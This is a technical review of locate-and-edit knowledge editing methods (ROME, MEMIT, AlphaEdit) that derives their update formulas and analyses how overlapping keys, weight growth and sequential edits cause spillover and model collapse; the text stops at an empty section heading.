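# Why knowledge edits disturb unrelated behavior in language models: overlapping keys, weight growth and disabling edits

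## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact, and what can go wrong

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, without training the model again. The most studied methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are locate-and-edit methods, which pick the weights that seem to hold a fact and rewrite them with a formula. They usually change the fact, but they also tend to change unrelated behavior, and after enough edits the model may stop producing sensible text. Researchers have traced these side effects mainly to overlap between stored facts, growth of the edited weights, and a few edits that break a model immediately. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

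The first record in CounterFact, a standard test set for these methods, contains an edit that changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The record, which *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints, also lists prompts about other people, such as Léon Blum, Montesquieu and François Bayrou, for whom the answer should stay French. Spillover here means any change in behavior that the editor did not intend, such as the edited model giving Montesquieu's native language as English.

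The same edit can end much worse. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) shows a Llama 3 model's answer about Darrieux's mother tongue after sequential editing with MEMIT. The model produces a jumble of languages and cities, then repeats the word "French" dozens of times. When edited with the method proposed in that paper, the model fluently answers "English" but adds that Darrieux was born in London, which was not a requested change. The new birthplace could be seen as damage or as a reasonable inference from the new fact.

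### Where the fact sits

Locate-and-edit methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). A triple represents the fact in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP's first matrix expands the token's vector, and a nonlinear function turns the result into a vector k. Its second matrix, W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk.

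*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies a subject and v is a value vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. These are different from the keys and values in attention blocks. If the columns of a matrix K are all the stored keys and the columns of V are the corresponding value vectors, the memory works to the extent that WK ≈ V.

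They looked in the MLPs because of an experiment called causal tracing. They ran factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. Then they restored single internal states to their clean values to see which ones brought the right answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

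Some cases differ from the averages (for "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive word is the first). Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also reported, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, surprising differences between what causal tracing locates and what editing achieves. The claim that these methods locate a fact therefore deserves some caution. The edit formula doesn't depend on that claim, because it can store a new pair in any such matrix.

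### One ROME edit, step by step

ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and takes the vector entering W at the name's last token. That vector depends on the text before the name, so ROME averages it over texts with random openings. The main text gives fifty openings, but the implementation notes give twenty, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without any openings, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

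The next step uses gradient descent to find the value vector. With the weights fixed, it adjusts a trial vector, which replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token, until the model completes the prompt with the new object. The loss is the average of −log P(new object) over the random openings, plus a penalty for changing how the model continues a phrase like "Danielle Darrieux is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model describing her as an actress.

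This step tends to overshoot. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured how confidently Llama 3 8B recalls facts. The average probability was 0.49 for facts from pretraining, 0.77 for facts inserted by MEMIT, and 0.99 for facts inserted by EMMET, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once.

The last step changes the weights. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that minimizes the total squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² on the old associations, subject to the exact condition Ŵk = v. The derivation is short:

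1. Before the edit, W is the best fit to the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. If V just means whatever W returns for K at present, this holds by definition.
2. The new condition brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the equation for the best fit becomes ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into Ŵk = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

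The ROME update is therefore

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k and v are the pair from the first two steps, and v − Wk is the residual, the difference between the value vector that the edit requires and the one that W returns now. The matrix C describes which directions keys ordinarily occupy. K itself is unknown because nobody has a list of everything a model has memorized, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions that ordinary keys often occupy and stretches those along directions they seldom occupy, so the edit acts mainly along the seldom-occupied directions. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the new matrix returns exactly v for the key k.

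The matrix that ROME adds is a column times a row, so it changes the output for any incoming key by some multiple of the same residual. The multiple is 1 for the edited key. It would be 0 for another subject's key if the two keys did not overlap, but the keys of stored facts do overlap, so the edit also changes outputs for other subjects. ROME makes the smallest disturbance that stores v exactly, but the formula does not cap its size, and for some facts it is large enough to break the model.

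### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. To write thousands, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gave up the exact condition. MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on the new ones, so the new facts compete with the old on similar terms. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective with a preservation part and a memorization part, where memorization is an equality in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT. MEMIT's solution is

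Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the new keys as columns, R holds their residuals, and C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. The number λ sets how heavily the old associations weigh. In ROME's formula the scale of C cancels, since C⁻¹ stands both above and below the line. In MEMIT the scale matters a great deal. Meng and colleagues used λ = 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that raising it protects unrelated answers and fluency while making the edits themselves less reliable.

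For a single fact the MEMIT formula reduces to

Δ = (v − Wk)(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

which is ROME's update with a 1 added to the denominator. Write q for kᵀC₀⁻¹k, and the edited matrix moves only q/(1 + q) of the way from the old value vector to the new one. When q is small, because the key is short or lies along heavily used directions, MEMIT stores only part of the edit. ROME would force the whole of it in.

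MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Gradient descent finds a target for the token's vector at layer 8, with the shift limited to less than three quarters of the vector's original length. MEMIT rewrites the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer because every rewrite alters what the later layers receive.

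AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) drops the preservation term and instead projects the update onto the null space of the old keys, which contains the directions those keys do not use. In theory, W then returns the same value vectors for the old keys as before. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so in practice the method treats a direction as unused when its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, AlphaEdit's counterpart of C, is below 0.01.

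ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit fit one scheme. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) puts separate weights on the two terms of MEMIT's objective, one for new facts and one for old facts. Letting the weight on new facts go to infinity gives ROME, and letting the weight on old facts go to infinity gives AlphaEdit.

### Single, batch and sequential editing

Early evaluations mostly made a single edit, tested the model, and restored the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing computes one update to the original model that makes all the edits together. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, or in small groups, to the same model. This is closer to practical use because facts go out of date at different times. Fang and colleagues, for instance, edited sequentially by inserting 2,000 facts in groups of 100.

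Whether edits are applied in one batch or one at a time matters about as much as the method. In the original MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, ROME degraded from 32 edits on, while MEMIT still worked at 10,000. But the MEMIT edits were applied in one batch and the ROME edits one by one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the schedule. Liu and colleagues held the method fixed and found that, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, batch editing remained effective after 10,000 edits, while both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits. The general explanation in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) is that small unintended changes accumulate and later edits partly overwrite earlier ones.

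The exact breaking point is less certain. Fang and colleagues found no loss of general ability in Llama 3 8B after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, which is hard to reconcile with failure at 2,000 unless the setup or the model variant explains the difference. That may well be so, since AlphaEdit was among the unstable methods on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in *KLOD* (2026), which also tested 3,000 sequential edits. Grouping the edits doesn't solve the problem either. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods did worse with ten facts per step than with one. However, the 500 steps added 5,000 facts, and the number of facts alone may explain part of that result.

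### Test sets and measures

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to insert, so the edit has to work against what the model has learned. Each record also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object. For an edit to Darrieux's native language, for example, one neighbor is Montesquieu, who was also a native French speaker. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbors because their internal representations should lie close to the edited subject's, where spillover is most likely.

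The older set, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, and it tests for spillover with a randomly chosen unrelated fact. This test is insensitive. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between about 23% and 25% after editing with each method Meng and colleagues tried, including methods that did visible harm on CounterFact. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the question format is another weakness. In about 70% of cases, a fact they had successfully edited in as a question did not appear when the model had to complete a sentence. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a day in 1869.

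On CounterFact the main measures compare two probabilities:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Locality, which papers also call specificity or neighborhood score, is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still the more probable of the two.

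Each measure is a choice between two options, so a model that has lost the relevant knowledge scores about 50 on all of them. GPT-J scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2 after 10,000 sequential ROME edits. On its own, the efficacy score looks like an improvement, because the unedited model prefers the false object only 15% of the time.

Generation entropy measures how varied a model's output is, based on the frequencies of two-word and three-word runs. It is about 620 to 635 for unedited models and falls when text becomes repetitive. It misses subtler harm. Human raters judged text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, though the two had almost the same entropy. To test general ability, researchers use downstream tasks unrelated to the edits, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or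 MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

By these measures, a single ROME edit has fairly small side effects. On GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 100% and generalization 96.4%, while locality fell from 78.1 to 75.4. On GPT-J, locality fell from 83.0 to 78.9.

### Four kinds of damage

Those lost points of locality reflect the mildest kind of damage, which is wrong answers about related subjects. When Gupta and colleagues applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-J, efficacy stayed near 100% for hundreds of edits in some runs while locality declined throughout. Checking only whether each new edit had worked would have missed this damage. Edits can also cause errors about the edited subject itself, which neighborhood prompts cannot detect. After a ROME edit changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL's output described the game as a standard for Microsoft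 Office.

A second kind of damage is the loss of earlier edits. In the same experiments, no subject was edited twice, so no later edit was meant to undo an earlier one, but earlier edits still slowly disappeared. MEMIT lost about a third as many as ROME. In principle, an earlier edit is just another stored fact, exposed to the same interference as the fact about Montesquieu's French. In practice, its loss is easy to count because the experimenter knows exactly which edits were made and when.

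Edits can also gradually weaken a model's general ability, even on tasks that involve none of the edited facts. Under ROME, GPT-J's scores on four language tasks fell as edits accumulated. Under MEMIT, GPT-J's scores held up, but the smaller GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before anything else failed. The tests used 200 examples per task, so the overall trend is more informative than small dips.

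The fourth kind is sudden collapse. With ROME it happened after between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, and with MEMIT on GPT-J after roughly 1,400. At that point the model lost most of its earlier edits at once and failed every downstream task, and new edits stopped working. The repeated "French" in the Darrieux example is typical of the text a collapsed model produces.

These kinds of damage often occur together, but one can occur without the others. In the 2025 experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored near 50 on efficacy, generalization and locality after 10,000 sequential MEMIT edits, with a generation entropy of 373. It had lost the edits, the neighboring facts and its fluency. After the same number of EMMET edits, the model still wrote varied text, with an entropy of 567, and 85% of its edits held, but its locality was 49.

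## How overlapping keys carry an edit to other facts

At the edited matrix, a change to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue can affect the output for Montesquieu's only if the keys for the two facts overlap. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the size of this effect. They attributed the overlap to superposition, a concept from research on how neural networks represent information, and concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason long runs of edits fail. Their algebra is sound, but their claims about how fast the damage grows and where the overlap comes from are weaker.

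### Why networks pack features together

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data.

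Their network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(MᵀMx + b)

Each column mᵢ of M is the direction of one feature, b holds adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Before the ReLU, the recovered value of feature i is ‖mᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(mᵢ·mₗ)xₗ + bᵢ. The first term is the signal, and the sum over all the other features is the interference. The interference is guaranteed to be zero only if mᵢ is at right angles to every other feature's direction.

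Without the ReLU, training roughly minimizes

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖mᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iₗ(mᵢ·mₗ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum penalizes leaving features out and the second penalizes overlap. A network of this kind never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. If only one feature is active, the ReLU wipes out any negative interference it causes, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive interference. Overlapping features are seldom active together, so the overlap costs little, and every extra feature improves the reconstruction.

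Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each of its two neighbors and about −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and the offset reduces the positive ones.

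A space with d dimensions holds only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. A large network could therefore store a great many sparse features, each overlapping slightly with many others. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

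Unlike in the toy network, no ReLU follows the matrix that ROME edits, so any interference in the matrix's output goes straight into the token's vector. Later layers may filter some of it out.

### How far another fact moves

Hu and colleagues extended ROME's formula from one edit to a series. Let W₀ be the original matrix and Wᵢ the matrix after edit i.

1. Edit i adds rᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) to the matrix, where the residual rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ depends on what the earlier edits have left behind.
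2. For the key kⱼ of another fact, the new matrix returns Wᵢkⱼ = Wᵢ₋₁kⱼ + p(i,j)rᵢ, where p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.
3. Adding up n edits gives Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σ p(i,j)rᵢ, with i running from 1 to n.

The overlap coefficient p(i,j) is the share of edit i's residual that is also added to the value vector of fact j. The result is exact for ROME, which edits a single layer, because the keys come from the layers below, which the edit doesn't change. It is approximate for MEMIT, where changes to lower layers alter the keys in higher ones.

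MEMIT's more cautious formula does not improve the ratio of damage to benefit for a single fact in a single layer. MEMIT moves the edited fact only q/(1 + q) of the way to its target, as the previous section showed. Multiplying its update by kⱼ shows that the other fact's shift shrinks by the same factor, so the other fact still moves p times as far as the edited one.

The sum also explains why earlier edits degrade more than later ones. ROME sets the value vector of fact j exactly at step j, so only later edits can disturb it. After 1,000 edits, the first edited fact has been exposed to 999 later updates, the last to none, and facts from pretraining to all 1,000.

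Hu and colleagues argued that an edit without loss requires p = 0, because the alternative, a residual of zero, would mean there was nothing to edit. This is correct for one edit, but the shifts from several edits could also cancel out, although nothing in ROME makes them do so. "Without loss" here means that the value vectors stay unchanged, and a model can still give the same answer after they shift slightly.

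Overlap is unavoidable once there are enough facts. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries each, so at most 16,384 keys could have zero overlap with one another. The key for any further subject must overlap with at least one of them.

### Overlap in whitened space

The overlap coefficient does not measure the angle between the original keys, because C⁻¹ stands between them. Whitening rescales the space of keys so that they vary equally, and without correlation, in all directions. The transformation that does this is C^(−½), since C^(−½)KKᵀC^(−½) is the identity matrix when C = KKᵀ. Writing zᵢ for the whitened key C^(−½)kᵢ gives

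p(i,j) = (zᵢ·zⱼ) / (zᵢ·zᵢ) = cos θ × ‖zⱼ‖ / ‖zᵢ‖

where θ is the angle between the whitened keys. So p is zero exactly when the whitened keys are at right angles.

A two-dimensional example shows how much whitening can matter. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary keys typically extend twice as far along the first axis as along the second. Whitening then halves the first coordinate. If the edited key is (2, 1), C⁻¹k is (0.5, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2. The effect on other keys is as follows:

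| Key | Whitened key | Cosine with (2, 1) before whitening | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The key (2, −1) looks fairly similar to the edited key, but the edit leaves its value vector unchanged. The two keys agree along the first axis, but the edit gives that axis less weight because ordinary keys use it heavily, and the difference along the second axis cancels the agreement. The keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half the residual, although their original cosines with the edited key are very different.

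The coefficient also depends on which fact is edited. An edit at (2, 1) adds half its residual to (2, 0), but an edit at (2, 0) adds its whole residual to (2, 1), because the whitened key (1, 0) is shorter than (1, 1). If an editor changes (2, 1) first and (2, 0) second, the second edit therefore adds its whole residual to the fact stored first, compared with only half in the opposite order. The coefficient can also be negative, or greater than 1 when the other whitened key is much longer.

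### Does the damage grow linearly?

Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends toward infinity. Their evidence is that when they repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. This steady decline shows that damage accumulates, but not how fast the sum of shifts grows. They also found that p averages about zero across pairs of facts, which suggests that the sum grows more slowly than linearly.

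This follows from the formula for the sum and is not an experimental finding. For a given fact, write pᵢ for the share it takes from edit i. The squared size of its total shift is

‖Σ pᵢrᵢ‖² = Σ pᵢ²‖rᵢ‖² + Σ pᵢpₗ(rᵢ·rₗ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different edits. If the coefficients have mean zero and the edits are independent, positive and negative terms in that sum balance out on average. With residuals of length ρ and a standard deviation of σ for p, the expected squared shift is nσ²ρ², so the shift itself is about σρ√n. A hundred times as many edits would make it ten times as large.

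The total shift grows linearly with the number of edits, n, if the individual shifts share a direction. If each shift has an average component of length m in that direction, these components add n²m² to the squared total, which is the larger part once n exceeds (σρ/m)². When m is a tenth the size of a typical shift, that takes about 100 edits, so even a weak alignment dominates over a long series. Growth is unbounded with or without a shared direction, so Hu and colleagues are right that the interference would eventually become large.

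Whitening also lets us roughly estimate the size of a typical overlap. If C comes from the same N keys whose overlaps are being averaged, the squares of p(i,j) over all j add up to 1/‖zᵢ‖². The average squared length of a whitened key is d/N, where d is the number of entries in a key. For a key of that length, p² averages 1/d, so a typical overlap is 1/√d. In GPT-J that is 1/128, or less than 1%. If residuals have constant size, the total shift would become as long as one residual after about 16,000 edits with random directions, or after 128 edits if every shift pointed the same way.

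ROME damages GPT-J within tens to hundreds of sequential edits, much sooner than expected if the shifts were random. This could be because subject keys overlap more than the ordinary Wikipedia keys used to compute C, because the shifts are aligned, or because the residuals grow as editing continues.

In a set like CounterFact, the shifts from different edits could plausibly align. If many edits change the mother tongue of French speakers to English, their keys may all overlap positively with Montesquieu's, and their residuals may all point toward English, so the shifts add up. The shifts would be more likely to have random signs if the edits had unrelated subjects and unrelated new objects.

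Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this alignment directly in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*. They defined noise as the squared size of the total change at an edited fact's key, minus the squared size of the change from its own edit. Expanding this difference gives terms that multiply the overlap between keys by the overlap between the output vectors of two edits. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit had a much lower average key overlap than MEMIT, but its edits still became less reliable as their number grew. The averages are of signed overlaps, so positive and negative values can cancel, and a lower average doesn't establish that the individual overlaps were smaller.

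Their own method, DeltaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's treatment of keys but changes the residuals. When the accumulated change at a new key passes a moving threshold, it makes the new residual nearly perpendicular to earlier ones. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, an earlier version of the same paper, tested the method with 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B. The new object was the model's top answer for 94% of edits, compared with 77% for AlphaEdit. This supports the idea that aligned residuals cause part of the damage, although the constraint may also shorten the residuals, which would reduce the damage on its own.

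The gain on zsRE was only about half a percentage point. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the target objects in zsRE being less similar to one another, which would fit the alignment explanation. But AlphaEdit already scored above 94% on zsRE, so it had little room to improve.

### The overlap that an edit needs

A high p is sometimes useful. If someone asks about Darrieux's native language in different words, the key may change slightly, and p between the original key and the new one must be high for the new answer to still appear.

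The share of the residual needed to change an answer depends on the strength of the edit. Assume that the log odds between two answers change in proportion to the shift in the value vector. Suppose the model originally favors French over English by ten to one, and the edit makes it favor English by ten to one. If a reworded question receives a share p of the residual, its answer switches to English once p is above one half. If the edit overshoots and favors English by a hundred to one, the threshold falls to one third. The same threshold applies to Montesquieu if the model starts with the same odds for him. Overshooting therefore makes an edit more robust to rewording but also more likely to spread to neighboring subjects.

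Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derived bounds for this conflict. The whitened similarity must be above a minimum for every way of referring to the subject, and below a maximum for every unrelated key. Both limits fall as the new value vector gets longer. A method could satisfy both only if the keys for different names of the same subject were close together and the keys for different subjects were well apart, and Yan and colleagues found that they often aren't. In Llama 2, rewording a subject generally cut the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, while the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlapped. One edit about Slovenia failed when the prompt called the country the "Republic of Slovenia".

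Rewording the text after the subject's name is easier to handle because, in a model that reads from left to right, that text cannot affect the key at the name's last token. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux's birthplace is" therefore produce exactly the same key, which identifies Darrieux but not the fact requested, and p between the two facts is 1.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) found in *MEMIT-Merge* that MEMIT succeeds less often when it edits several facts about the same subject together. They compared two sets of edits with the same relations and objects. One used a different subject for each fact, and the other used "John Smith" throughout. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two facts about John Smith and was below 50% with ten. With 100 facts on Llama 3 8B Instruct, it was 38%, compared with 99% for different subjects.

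The failure comes from the least-squares fit. One key can have only one value vector, so the best fit to several targets is their average, and with ten facts each target gets a tenth of the weight. MEMIT-Merge instead searches for a single value vector that produces all the new answers, which raised the success rate for the 100 facts to 71%. One value vector can therefore hold many facts about a subject, but not an unlimited number.

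The shared key may also explain some of the damage described earlier. An edit to Darrieux's mother tongue adds its full residual to the same value vector the model uses for her birthplace. ROME's penalty for changing how the model describes the subject can limit the effect on the birthplace. Keeping different subjects' keys apart cannot, because both facts use the same subject's key. The same applies to the errors about the video game *Sonic Drift 2*.

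### Is key overlap really superposition?

Hu and colleagues treat editing without loss as impossible exactly when superposition exists. This assumes that each key is a single feature in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, but a key is more likely a combination of many features. Suppose a network had a separate, perpendicular direction for every feature, including one for being French. The keys of Darrieux and Montesquieu would both contain that direction, so they could overlap without superposition.

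*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, distinguishes two ways a network can represent items with shared neurons, composition and superposition. In composition, a network might have one neuron for each color and one for each shape, so a red circle and a red square both activate the "red" neuron. This lets the network apply what it has learned about red things to new shapes. In superposition, items share neurons without having anything in common. For example, a denser code could fit 16 colored shapes into four neurons by giving each an arbitrary pattern. Networks can combine the two strategies, but using more of one leaves less room for the other.

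Whitening doesn't remove the overlap that comes from composition. Features shared by almost every subject contribute little to p, but two subjects that share a rare feature can have a large p.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed if each overlaps with at least one other and a decoder can still recover them, which includes overlap between related features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in stretches of Wikipedia text. When the compressed representation was small, or when training penalized large weights, words that occurred together got similar directions. "December" then helped the network recover "Christmas", so the interference was useful. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues,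 correlated features took perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions, and lay side by side or merged when there weren't.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) also distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a space because they are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the useful kind of interference to the argument by Hinton and colleagues (1986) that overlapping representations generalize automatically. Broader definitions of superposition can include these cases, but the cases weaken the suggestion that key overlap is just a side effect of limited capacity.

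The strongest overlaps that Hu and colleagues report come from where the method reads the key, and probably have little to do with how the model packs facts together. In GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues took such pairs as evidence that the model treats closely related knowledge alike. But in every pair with a value of 1.00, the subjects share an ending, such as "-ovsky", "-aud" or ".1". GPT-J's MLPs run in parallel with attention, so the MLP in the first layer receives only the current token. Subjects with the same last token must therefore have the same key there, whether or not they are related.

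Hu and colleagues also found weaker overlap in larger models, and suggested that such models have enough capacity to store facts more separately. The 1/√d estimate predicts that whitening alone would produce some of this decline, even with random keys, because keys in larger models usually have more dimensions.

Comparing different models is one way to separate overlap caused by shared tokens or features from overlap caused by superposition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, another informal note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points. Useful connections tended to match across the two networks, while those produced by interference varied. Hu and colleagues found that many of the largest overlaps occur between the same pairs of facts in models with different architectures and training data. By that test, these recurring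 overlaps look like the result of shared tokens or features, and the small overlaps that vary from model to model are more likely to come from superposition.

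## How much keys overlap in real models

The damage overlapping keys can do depends on how large p usually is in trained models. Hu and colleagues measured p at every layer of 11 open models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They drew 128 CounterFact facts at random from those that every model completed correctly, and took each key at the last token of the subject. They estimated C from Wikipedia text, as ROME does. Because p can differ between the two directions of a pair, the 128 facts give 16,256 values per layer, excluding each fact's overlap with itself.

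In every layer, most of these values were close to zero and a few were much larger. Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller samples and found that the distribution stopped changing before the sample reached 128 facts. A sample of that size is enough to describe typical overlap, but not rare cases. An edit that strongly affects one fact in a thousand would disturb many facts in a language model, but a sample of 127 other facts has only about a one in eight chance of including any of them.

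### Why most overlaps are near zero

Hu and colleagues interpret the peak at zero as a sign that models store facts in perpendicular directions as far as their capacity allows, but whitening would produce this peak even if models didn't. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a paper on editing several facts about one subject, points out that the whitened keys of unrelated facts are uncorrelated, so their products should be close to zero.

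We can bound the average of p even more directly. The scale of C cancels in p, so we can take C to be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. Let z be a whitened key with d entries.

1. Whitening makes the average of zzᵀ the identity matrix, so the average squared length of z is d.
2. If μ is the mean whitened key, the product of two independently drawn keys averages ‖μ‖².
3. The covariance matrix of z is I − μμᵀ. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖μ‖² is at most 1.

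The numerator of p therefore averages at most 1, while the denominator is typically about d, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. So any set of keys that resembles the Wikipedia sample will have an average p near zero, regardless of how the model stores facts.

Angles between keys also need to be compared with chance. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between whitened keys centered on 90 degrees, while the angles between the original keys did not. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, and random directions in a space that large are also about 90 degrees apart, with a standard deviation of roughly half a degree. The more informative finding is the long tail of pairs with angles much smaller than expected by chance.

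### What kurtosis measures

Hu and colleagues compared models using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is higher when most values are close to the mean and a few are far away. Hu and colleagues treat high kurtosis as a sign of weak superposition, because a sharper peak at zero means more pairs of facts are nearly perpendicular.

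By this measure, superposition tends to weaken as models grow within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It is stronger in later layers, where kurtosis is lower. Hu and colleagues explain the difference between layers by suggesting that early layers handle grammar, which is relevant to almost every sentence, while later layers handle meanings that come up rarely. Rare features are the ones that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed together.

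However, kurtosis doesn't measure how large the overlaps are. If every value of p were ten times as large, each edit would shift other facts ten times as far, but the kurtosis would be the same. Kurtosis also depends heavily on a few extreme values. In GPT-J's first layer, 14 of the 16,256 values are 1.00. If the rest follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/128, the size of a random overlap in GPT-J, the kurtosis is about 1,000. Spreading those other values three times as widely would lower it to about 430, which fits Hu and colleagues' reading of lower kurtosis as stronger superposition. But if the 14 complete overlaps disappeared, the kurtosis would fall to 3, and the same reading would imply much stronger superposition.

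The trend across layers may have another explanation. In the first layer, the few pairs of subjects that end in the same token raise the kurtosis. As later layers add context, the keys can move apart, which lowers the kurtosis even if the model doesn't pack its features more tightly.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that token identity fades in this way. They trained linear classifiers to recover the current token from the internal states of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, and partly recovered in later layers. The standard deviation of p would be more useful than its kurtosis, because it determines how fast randomly directed shifts build up.

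### The pairs with the largest overlaps

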